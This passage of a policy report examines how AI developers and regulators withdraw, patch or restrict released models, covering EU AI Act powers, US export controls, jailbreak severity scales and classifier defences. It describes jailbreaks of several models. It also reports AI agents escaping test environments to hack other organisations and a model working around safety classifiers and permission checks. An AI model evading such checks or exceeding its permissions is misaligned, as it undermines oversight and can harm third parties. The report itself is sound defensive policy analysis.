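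OpenAI says it will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is too high, unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough. It treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. When it approves a model, it records why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning.

OpenAI could easily use that record as a trigger for withdrawal. It might write, for example, that its case depends on a classifier blocking nearly all requests for help with pathogens, and that it will close access to the model if the classifier's success rate falls below a certain level. OpenAI currently writes down the conditions but attaches no action to them. For models covered by the European Union's AI Act, it promises to reassess the risk and update its report on the model, as appropriate, if it has reasonable grounds to think the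 basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice, or if a more capable model is due in less than a month. The last exception applies even though the old model can stay in use after the new one arrives.

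If something goes wrong, OpenAI's response teams investigate and, "if necessary", act to contain the incident. They then work on longer-term solutions and may hold a retrospective. These steps could include restricting or withdrawing a model, or only a small repair, and OpenAI does not name who would choose. In an announcement about its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI explained that its Safety Advisory Group recommends whether a model is safe enough to deploy and the company's leadership decides. The same people might well decide on a withdrawal, but that is an inference from how OpenAI handles launches.

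### How much to specify in advance

Developers have good reasons to leave parts of their frameworks open. Google DeepMind argues that it can't always anticipate which safeguards will suit models more advanced than today's, so it may choose them when a model reaches the threshold. Karnofsky adds that a badly chosen rule can do harm, because staff may focus on meeting its exact wording, neglect more useful work, and come to resent safety rules in general. His example of the ASL-3 protections also applies to withdrawal. If Anthropic's safeguards had not been ready in May 2025, a rule requiring withdrawal whenever serious doubt remained could have kept a model off the market for nine months or more over a danger nobody could confirm.

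Section 6.2 shows that a developer can avoid most of these problems while still committing to an outcome. Anthropic did not have to predict which repair would work. It could use any measure that was safe enough, prefer the one that disrupted customers least, and keep the model's other abilities available. Withdrawal came only if these measures failed. Without foreseeing the next jailbreak, a company can decide in advance who may order a withdrawal, how long a temporary fix may run, which model will take over, and what evidence would justify a return. Section 6.2 covered all of these in some form except the time limit.

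Karnofsky's account of how the old policy worked is some of the best evidence for specific promises. He believes that Anthropic's models became harder to jailbreak for the most dangerous uses than they would have been without such a policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy. Engineers then had to build the classifiers into the product and keep them cheap to run, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and partners had to run the same protections on their own platforms. Karnofsky isn't sure the result was worth the effort, but he thinks a clear shared goal got many busy departments to cooperate. The urgency disappeared when the company turned to ASL-4, whose goals seemed "daunting and abstract".

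By Karnofsky's reasoning, a written plan for withdrawing a model looks like a promising commitment. It depends on many departments and outside partners, as the classifiers did, and a company could write and rehearse one without first working out how to stop state-backed thieves. He also thinks that commitments can work without being ironclad, because companies don't like to fall short of standards they have publicly set for themselves. A company that departed from a published withdrawal plan would at least have to explain why.

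However, embarrassment is a weak form of enforcement, and a company can avoid much of it by changing the policy first. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can propose a change, and the board can approve it after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect but doesn't have to give earlier notice. Customers or governments that want a promise the developer can't rewrite on its own would need to put it in a contract or a law.

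## What laws and official codes require

Among the main European and American laws on advanced AI, only the European Union's AI Act expressly lets a regulator have a general-purpose model withdrawn or recalled. State laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to publish plans and report incidents. When the US government wanted to cut off a released model in June 2026, it used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals.

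| Instrument | Who acts | What can happen to a released model | Finding needed | Speed | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall in the EU | Action is "necessary and appropriate" | No deadline | Covered, but only through the developer |
| EU interim measures | European Commission | Removal from the EU market | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act | Before formal proceedings | Covered, but only through the developer |
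| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The developer | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Risk is unacceptable or soon will be | No deadline | Covered, but only through the developer |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | State authorities | No required withdrawal; fines for the developer | Breach of duties on plans, reports or audits | Deadlines for incident reports only | Duties fall on the developer |
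| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer | Full shutdown | Conditions in the developer's own plan | "Promptly" | Only copies the developer controls |
| US export controls | Commerce Department | License needed for foreign access | Unacceptable risk of foreign military-intelligence use | At once | Published weights generally exempt |

### The European power to withdraw a model

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, may request that a developer meet its duties under the Act, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (European Commission, *Article 93*). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed other parts of the Act but left this article unchanged. The Commission has been able to use this power since August 2, 2026.

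The Commission can fine a company that refuses such a request. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the Act, gives the maximum as 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply before imposing a fine. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the company at least 21 days to respond. A developer willing to risk the fine could keep its model available during this process.

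Article 93 of the EU AI Act is vague about how much evidence the Commission needs to request a model's withdrawal. The Commission may request measures to reduce a risk only after evaluating the model and finding a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale harm across the EU. The clause on withdrawal has no such condition, so read literally, it would let the Commission request withdrawal on weaker evidence than it needs for milder measures. A company would probably challenge that reading in court.

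The implementing regulation provides a faster route. If the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the EU market, before opening proceedings for a fine. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight suggests the developer has broken the Act. This power may also face a legal challenge, because it appears in a procedural regulation and not in the Act's articles on general-purpose models.

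Outsiders can start the process too. A panel of independent scientists can send a formal alert about a dangerous model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. Companies that build products on a model can file complaints, and national regulators can ask the Commission to act. When the Commission evaluates a model itself, it can demand access to the weights and to anything the developer's employees can use.

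The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" for AI systems, the products built around models, but not for the models themselves. Withdrawing a system means stopping further supply, while recalling it means trying to have it returned, taken out of service or disabled. If the same meanings apply to models, switching off a hosted model for existing customers is closer to a recall. For an open-weight model, withdrawal would mean taking down the download page. The Commission could also request a recall, but the developer could not carry it out.

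Developers of open-weight models are exempt from many of the Act's duties, but they lose most of that exemption if their model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model can pose such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models released before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The rules apply only to models on the EU market, so a withdrawal under Article 93 need not affect users elsewhere.

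The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On September 11, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Its capacity is limited, however. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before these powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

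The first big cases may not settle how Article 93 works for a released model. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organizations. The Commission says it has so far only requested information. The Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing. A developer could not use that argument to defend a model it was already selling to the public.

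### What the EU Code of Practice adds

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary document that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer should do without waiting for the Commission.

A signatory must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, including a safety margin in case its tests are weak or users break its safeguards. It may keep a model on the market only while the risk stays within that level. If the risk becomes unacceptable, or foreseeably will soon, the signatory must take "appropriate measures". These include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model "as necessary", adding safeguards, and reassessing the risk before proceeding.

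This gives a developer a reason to act early. If a model seems likely to reach an unacceptable score within two months, the developer can't wait for the next scheduled test. The new assessment is also a condition for the model's return, which the three companies' current frameworks lack.

Under the Code, the developer judges whether the risk is acceptable, and the words "as necessary" let it restrict or patch a model instead of withdrawing it. The Code sets no deadline for that choice. The developer should update its report to the AI Office "within a reasonable amount of time" if events undermine its case for keeping the model available.

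The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are much tighter. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of weights), 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The first report must describe what the company has done or plans to do, and the company must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. The Code does not require the company to suspend the model in the meantime.

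For open-weight models, the Code is most effective before release. Safeguards must suit the way a company distributes its model, and the Code lists withholding the weights at first as one option. Once a company publishes the weights, its duty to protect them from theft ends. A company also has no duty to protect the weights of a model less capable than one whose weights are already public.

Signing the Code does not protect a company from enforcement. The Future of Life Institute notes that the Commission plans to supervise signatories mainly by checking whether they follow the Code. A company that kept selling a model it had judged unacceptably risky would break its commitment, and the Commission could respond with a request under Article 93.

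### State laws on plans, incidents and audits

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls it the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI (the most advanced models). Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on their models and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives the deadline for reporting incidents as 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent. The law does not give the office power to order a model off the market.

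SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its published framework. A company that promised to withdraw any model above a certain threshold could therefore be fined for keeping one available. A company that promised only to "consider" withdrawal would be much harder to penalize, which gives companies a reason to keep their withdrawal promises vague. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

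Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. A California State Assembly analysis lists several concessions to opponents, including the removal of independent audits that would have started in 2030. The Assembly also raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, restores the audit requirement that California dropped. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier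 developers, starting in 2028. An auditor may find that a company has ignored its own plan for a released model, but a yearly audit is too slow for an emergency.

### The full shutdown duty in SB 1047

California came close to passing a stricter law in 2024, SB 1047, sponsored by Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The developer's safety plan would also have had to describe in detail when it would use that ability.

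A full shutdown would have meant stopping the model's training and every copy or modified version that the developer controlled. The developer would have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run models. This could have stopped copies outside the developer's control that were running on large rented clusters.

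The final bill's shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, which answered an objection from supporters of open-weight models. If developers had been responsible for shutting down every copy, nobody could have published weights and obeyed the law. The bill relied on caution before release, barring developers from making available any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. It would have done little about copies already downloaded if testers later discovered a danger.

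Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Both objections concern which models the bill covered, so a lawmaker could accept them and still require developers to be able to switch off a hosted model.

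### Export controls as an emergency brake

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which sensitive goods, software and technology need an export license. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on that company without a new public rule. On June 12, 2026, BIS sent one to Anthropic covering Claude Fable 5 and a related model, Claude Mythos 5.

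Cyber Security News reports that, besides shipments abroad, the order covered transfers between or within foreign countries and the release of the models to foreign persons inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had launched both models three days before the order, and it turned them off for everyone.

The letter's legal basis was narrower than its effect. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that BIS relied on rules against helping foreign military-intelligence services, which name specific countries such as China and Russia. The law firm says the models' reported offensive abilities give a factual basis for concern, but it calls a worldwide license requirement on these grounds, covering every foreign person regardless of country or purpose, "without precedent". A customer with employees in Canada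 has sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the government exceeded its authority.

It is also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export. A foreign customer who asks Claude a question receives an answer but not the weights. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review notes that each answer is clearly "released" to the user, but the letter named the models and did not say which answers contained controlled technology. BIS has said that potential access is not a release. The essay suggests that BIS could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items instead.

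In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the export control list, but the Commerce Department announced four months later that it would rescind the rule. The rule had exempted published weights, in keeping with a general principle that export rules don't apply to software already available to the public. Even a well-founded export order would therefore do little to restrict an open-weight model after release.

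Export controls restrict foreigners, so they would not by themselves stop an American from using a dangerous model to attack a hospital. But BIS can impose them in a day and then license particular users. Mayer Brown reports that the department authorized release of the models to specific trusted partners.

### How a product recall differs

When a drug company discovers a contaminated batch, it can use the lot number to trace which wholesalers and pharmacies received it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then classifies the recall. Class I means the product has a reasonable chance of causing serious harm or death, Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, and Class III covers products unlikely to hurt anyone. The class helps determine how far down the supply chain the recall goes and how widely the company must warn people.

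The company also has to check that the recall worked. Depending on the danger, it may contact every customer that received the product, or a sample as small as 2 percent, to confirm that they got the notice and acted on it. For most drugs, the FDA can only request a recall, much as the Commission does under Article 93, but the FDA's request comes with an established procedure for tracing the product and measuring the result.

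AI law has no real equivalent. The Code's incident deadlines come closest to severity classes, but they set how soon a company must report, not how quickly it must restrict a model or whom it must warn. No rule requires copies of a model to carry traceable numbers, and a user can rename or alter an open-weight model in minutes.

Tracing a withdrawn model is easier when the developer hosts it, because the developer can see whether its own machines are still running it, but harder when cloud partners or customers also hold copies. The Code requires a fresh risk assessment before a company proceeds with a withdrawn model, but neither the Code nor Article 93 sets out a check that every partner has stopped running the old one.

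## Patching the safeguards of a model in use

The least disruptive response to a newly discovered danger is to repair the model's safeguards and keep the model in service. The developer of a hosted model usually updates a classifier, a small system it can replace without retraining the model. Anthropic patched Claude Fable 5 this way after Amazon researchers got past its safeguards in June 2026, although the government's export order took the model offline in the meantime.

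A patch starts when someone notices a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), outside researchers can report jailbreaks of the model through HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, and the company is creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic also searches its own records, and when it launched Fable 5 it required all traffic to be stored for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. It has since relaxed that rule for eligible businesses, which, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, can use the model without any stored data until the company finishes a system that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage. Until then, Anthropic is less likely to spot a new jailbreak in those customers' traffic.

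The developer's staff then try to reproduce the jailbreak, which shows them how reliably it works and gives them examples for training a fix. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic and the administration disagreed about the evidence from the start. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, recounts that Anthropic initially described a possible narrow jailbreak supported only by "verbal evidence", while the administration cited a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic later spent two weeks reviewing the jailbreak report with Amazon and the government.

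CNAS wants a permanent process for such cases. The National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing center, would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variations, and test them on other companies' models.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Jailbreaks range from those that get a model to answer one mildly sensitive question to those that unlock nearly everything it can do. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores.

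| Axis | What reviewers ask | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the technique take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Expert-level results, or a large speedup for experts | Existing tools offer the same help |
| Breadth | How many targets or types of attack does it work on? | Many | A single software flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns the technique into an attack? | One prompt is enough | Skilled prompting and many retries |
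| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker learn the technique? | Already public | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Reviewers may raise the level set by the total if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. They might raise it because the technique exposed a previously unknown flaw in widely used software, because the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak, or because an attacker could combine it with another unfixed jailbreak.

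Anthropic illustrates the scale with a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. Assuming no other tool could find the flaw then, the jailbreak would have given attackers something new and rated well above zero. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same result from the model gives attackers no capability gain. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak rates CJS-0.

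A rating therefore depends heavily on the comparison with other tools. Anthropic's tests found that other models could do what Fable 5 did for Amazon, which would put that technique at or near the bottom of the scale. But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If that is right, the rating would be much higher. A developer could also still score its own model leniently, since the floor only stops it from overriding an inconvenient total.

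Other scales use different criteria. CNAS would ask whether a jailbreak survives long conversations and long autonomous tasks, for which Anthropic's draft has no separate axis. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, used by a program that collects jailbreak reports, gives a score from 0 to 10 and bases 40 percent of it on how many vendors and models the technique affects. A jailbreak that worked on models from all five vendors in a test would earn 2.5 points for the number of vendors, compared with 0.5 for one that worked on a single vendor's models. This helps rank techniques across the industry, but a developer deciding whether its own model needs an immediate patch has to know what an attacker could do with that model.

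Anthropic promises to start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is among the most severe, such as one that attackers are already using against power grids or banks.

### Training a better classifier

Staff may have only one or two examples of a new jailbreak, and attackers will alter it once the original stops working. In *Rapid Response*, an early experiment, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether so few examples are enough. They showed each defense one successful example of each of six known types of attack. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per type, applying the same trick to other harmful requests. The researchers combined the imitations with harmless questions from real chatbot users and built five kinds of defense for three models.

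The best defense was a retrained classifier that checked requests before the model saw them. On average, it cut the success rate of the original attacks by 99.6 percent and that of altered versions by 93.6 percent. A defense based on text-matching rules also worked well against the original attacks, but its effectiveness fell much more against the altered ones. Generating more imitations greatly improved the results. The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless questions than before, partly because the researchers adjusted its threshold to hold that rate steady.

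Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could spot successful jailbreaks. They also wrote the altered attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker can study the patched system and design a new attack against it. Their results show that a single example of a jailbreak can help a great deal in blocking altered versions of it, but a developer should expect to have to patch the model again.

Anthropic's classifiers learn from written rules as well as from examples of attacks. In the method described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), staff write a "constitution" listing what is allowed and forbidden, and a language model generates training examples from it. Classifiers trained on these examples check both requests and answers. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts on an early version, no tester found a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's on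 most of the test questions. A later version refused an extra 0.38 percent of real traffic and added about 24 percent to the computing needed to run the model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reduced both the extra computation and the refusals of harmless requests by checking in two stages. A check that needs little computation screens every exchange, and a larger classifier examines only the suspicious ones. The researchers also tried linear probes, which are simple calculations on the model's internal activity as it answers. A probe and a separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than two similar classifiers would. To compare designs fairly, the researchers set each one to refuse 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from human jailbreak attempts.

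According to CNAS, testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's January 2026 defenses, though they found narrower ones. A month later, AISI developed a stronger automated attack that needs only a model's responses. In April, it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

Accounts of how well Fable 5 resisted jailbreaks differ slightly. According to CNAS, the model's documentation reports that AISI jailbroke it within hours in single exchanges and within days in longer autonomous tasks. Anthropic's launch announcement mentions only "progress towards" a universal jailbreak. Three weeks later, the company said nobody had found one.

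### How many harmless requests a patch blocks

Before rolling out a new classifier, staff have to check how often it blocks harmless requests. Even a low error rate affects many people, because almost all requests are harmless.

Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are seriously harmful. Its classifier catches 99 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the others. Each day it would block 99 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. If each request came from a different person, closing the account of everyone who triggered the classifier would punish about 500 innocent users for each guilty one.

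Making the classifier stricter usually increases the number of wrongly blocked requests. A stricter setting might catch 99.9 percent of harmful requests but wrongly block 1 percent of harmless ones. The service would then miss one harmful request every ten days instead of one a day, and would block another 50,000 harmless requests daily. A developer might accept that for questions about making a pathogen more contagious, but it would be hard to justify for a hacking trick that anyone can find with a search engine.

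A catch rate of 99 percent is also less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. However, the attacker would probably trigger the classifier dozens of times first. One block is weak evidence against a user, but dozens from the same account give the developer good reason to investigate. Anthropic wanted Fable 5's safeguards to work this way, making jailbreaks take enough time and resources that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale.

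### Rollout and notice to users

The developer then has to install the new classifier everywhere the model runs. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on its own services on July 1 and promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms as quickly as possible. Because the model was already offline, any delay at a partner only kept customers waiting. But when a model is still in use, a patch has to reach every platform at about the same time, just as a withdrawal does.

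When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a message. *Behold Mythos!* notes that customers can also set Fable 5 to refuse such requests outright.

Anthropic also tried safeguards that users could not see. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* reports that the company chose them because it could target them more narrowly and so block very few harmless requests. It dropped the secrecy after complaints and called it "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic acknowledged that visible safeguards are easier to bypass, presumably because attackers learn from each notice that an attempt has failed. It therefore expected to block more legitimate machine-learning work while it tuned the system.

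### The Fable 5 patch and its safety margin

Anthropic had decided to block many harmless requests even before the Amazon report. It sorts hacking-related requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited:** work that mainly helps attackers, such as writing ransomware.
- **High-risk dual use:** work that both attackers and professional security testers do, such as turning a software flaw into a working attack.
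- **Low-risk dual use:** work that mostly helps defenders, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find.
- **Benign:** ordinary work such as debugging and installing security updates.

Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block all prohibited and high-risk requests. They also deliberately block many low-risk requests and some benign ones, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin". A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

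The margin gives the developer some room for error. A minor jailbreak may only get the user an answer that the classifier would have blocked as a precaution. A more serious one gives access to a particular harmful ability, and a universal jailbreak gives access to a whole class of them. Anthropic classed the Amazon technique as minor.

Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behavior in Amazon's report. According to the company, the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and in a very small fraction of cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Johnson's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gives the rate as 99.9 percent, which could mean only a tenth as many failures, but Anthropic's post doesn't support that figure. The post also omits how many attempts the company tested and how well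 the classifier handles altered versions of the technique.

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how much more often. Johnson points out that security professionals were already complaining that Fable 5 blocked much of their routine defensive work.

CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the patch, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of a government body's view, and it also covers the old safeguards, which Amazon had just bypassed. CAISI evidently did not think one bypass made the whole system weak. In the statement Johnson quotes, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", but he did not comment on the classifier.

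Anthropic spent the following months trying to block fewer harmless requests. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to spell out harmless uses and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then generated new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful questions and those that could serve either research or weapons work. In the company's tests, the update cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

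In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and estimated that the hacking safeguards would intervene about 60 percent less often per session for people using its coding tool. Some of that drop comes from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a wider safety margin, because the model is better at hacking than its predecessor, and fewer mistaken blocks than at Fable 5's launch. Testers found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

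The Amazon researchers had mainly got Fable 5 to find software flaws, and in one case to show how to exploit one. Anthropic's June patch was a classifier trained to stop this. About two months later, Anthropic let everyone use the next model to find flaws, though not to write exploits. The patch may have been a reasonable way to get Fable 5 back into service, but much of what it blocked was apparently not dangerous enough to keep blocking.

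### Other ways to repair a model

A classifier is one of several things a developer can change.

| Repair | What changes | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier update | The system that checks requests and answers | The model's weights stay the same | It blocks some harmless requests |
| New instructions | Text that the model receives along with each request | The developer can do it almost at once | The model may not follow them |
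| Retraining | The model's weights | The model itself refuses more reliably | The developer has to test the whole model again |
| Removing knowledge | The model's weights | A jailbreak has less to extract | Legitimate users lose the ability too |
| Fallback model | Which model answers risky requests | Users still get an answer | The answer may be worse |

Developers can give a model new instructions to make it safer. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its Claude app improved how Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, handled harmful requests. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, adding defensive text to each request also reduced successful attacks, but by less than retraining the classifier did. Jailbreaks work by getting a model to disregard its developer's instructions, so adding another instruction is a fragile defense. Instructions in the developer's own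 app also don't automatically apply to products that other companies build on the model.

Retraining changes the model itself, but it takes longer and can affect how the model behaves on unrelated tasks. The fix also may not last. Peng and colleagues cite a method called representation rerouting, which changes how a model internally processes harmful requests. It made models much harder to jailbreak, but people publicly broke it within hours of its release.

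Removing dangerous knowledge from a model would be the most thorough repair if it worked reliably, but training often suppresses an ability without erasing it, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged in 2023. Even reliable removal would be a problem for a company like Anthropic, which uses the same weights for Fable 5 and for Mythos 5, the version it gives to vetted security teams, because those teams would lose the hacking skills too. Classifiers let the company block a request from the public and allow the same request from a hospital's security staff.

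A fallback model reduces the harm from wrongly blocked requests, because a programmer whose debugging question triggers the classifier still gets help. But the riskiest requests also go to a model with weaker defenses. SC Media reports that Anthropic found an automated attacker succeeded in 5.4 percent of attempts against Fable 5 and 56.6 percent against Opus 4.8, though most of the test tasks were simple. The arrangement therefore depends on Opus 4.8 lacking the dangerous abilities.

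### When a patch is not enough

A classifier patch doesn't protect copies of a model that the developer can't reach. Even on a hosted model, a jailbreak keeps working while staff train and test the fix. If the jailbreak seriously helps attackers, the developer needs a cruder measure in the meantime, such as sending every question in that field to a fallback model. Some jailbreaks may have no quick fix because they exploit an ability that the model needs for ordinary work. Anthropic's draft severity scale treats this as a reason to raise the rating.

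If researchers keep finding variations of a jailbreak within hours of each patch, that is a sign of a wider weakness, and the developer should stop assuming that the next update will fix it. The developer also shouldn't assume that blocking the few requests in a report will fix a universal jailbreak, because the jailbreak would still work on other requests.

Sometimes the danger comes from the model's own behavior rather than from a user's misuse. In its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a task in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored. The company saw no sign that the model was pursuing goals of its own. A better classifier might catch some of this behavior, but a developer can't rely on it alone if the model sometimes gets around it.

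A company may also decide that its safeguards as a whole aren't improving quickly enough. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026, so that its safety and security work could keep up. The pause covers new releases and doesn't remove models already in use.

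For those models, CNAS proposes matching the response to the severity of the jailbreak. A developer would first patch the particular technique and then, if necessary, strengthen the safeguards more broadly. In more serious cases, the developer would require identity verification or end public access.

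## Narrowing who can use a model and for what

When a developer can't patch a model's safeguards well enough, it can keep the model available to fewer people or for fewer purposes. Most of these restrictions work only if the developer knows something about its users, and a company that sells access to anyone with an email address and a payment card may know very little about them.

### What each restriction requires

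| Restriction | Threat it suits | What the developer must know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts | A few people who misuse the model | Which accounts they use | They open new accounts or borrow someone else's |
| Admitting only vetted users | An ability that is dangerous in general but useful to a known profession | Who each user is and what work they do | Attackers take over an approved account, or an insider misuses one |
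| Checking identity | Anonymous misuse | Which real person is behind an account | People use false or borrowed documents, or pass honestly and then do harm |
| Blocking regions | Uses that are illegal or especially risky in some places | Where each user is | Users route their traffic through another country |
| Capping volume | Harm that depends on scale, such as mass propaganda | Which accounts belong to the same person | Users spread the work over many accounts |
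| Removing tools | Harm that requires the model to act, for instance by browsing the web | Which customers' products depend on the tool | Users connect the model's answers to tools of their own |
| Removing fine-tuning | Customers who train the safeguards away | Which custom versions already exist | Ordinary jailbreaks still work |

O'Brien and colleagues proposed that developers block people by internet address or through some form of verification. Several people may share an internet address, and a determined user can change it. If a new account takes two minutes to open, closing the old one delays an abuser by two minutes. Identity checks strengthen bans by making new accounts harder to open, although they can't show what someone intends to do.

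A ban is less targeted when people reach the model through another company's product, because closing that company's account cuts off all its users. O'Brien and colleagues note that the developer could single out one abuser only if the company checked its own users and shared the results.

How well a volume cap works depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose a service allows each account 200 requests a day. A propagandist who needs 20,000 a day has to run 100 accounts, which costs money and creates a pattern the developer may notice. But someone who wants one good answer about a pathogen will stay under any cap that leaves the service usable.

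Removing a feature requires the least knowledge about users, because the developer can remove it for everybody. The disadvantage is that everybody loses it unless the developer makes exceptions. O'Brien and colleagues suggest, for instance, letting outside auditors fine-tune a model when other customers can't.

### Project Glasswing and the schemes that followed

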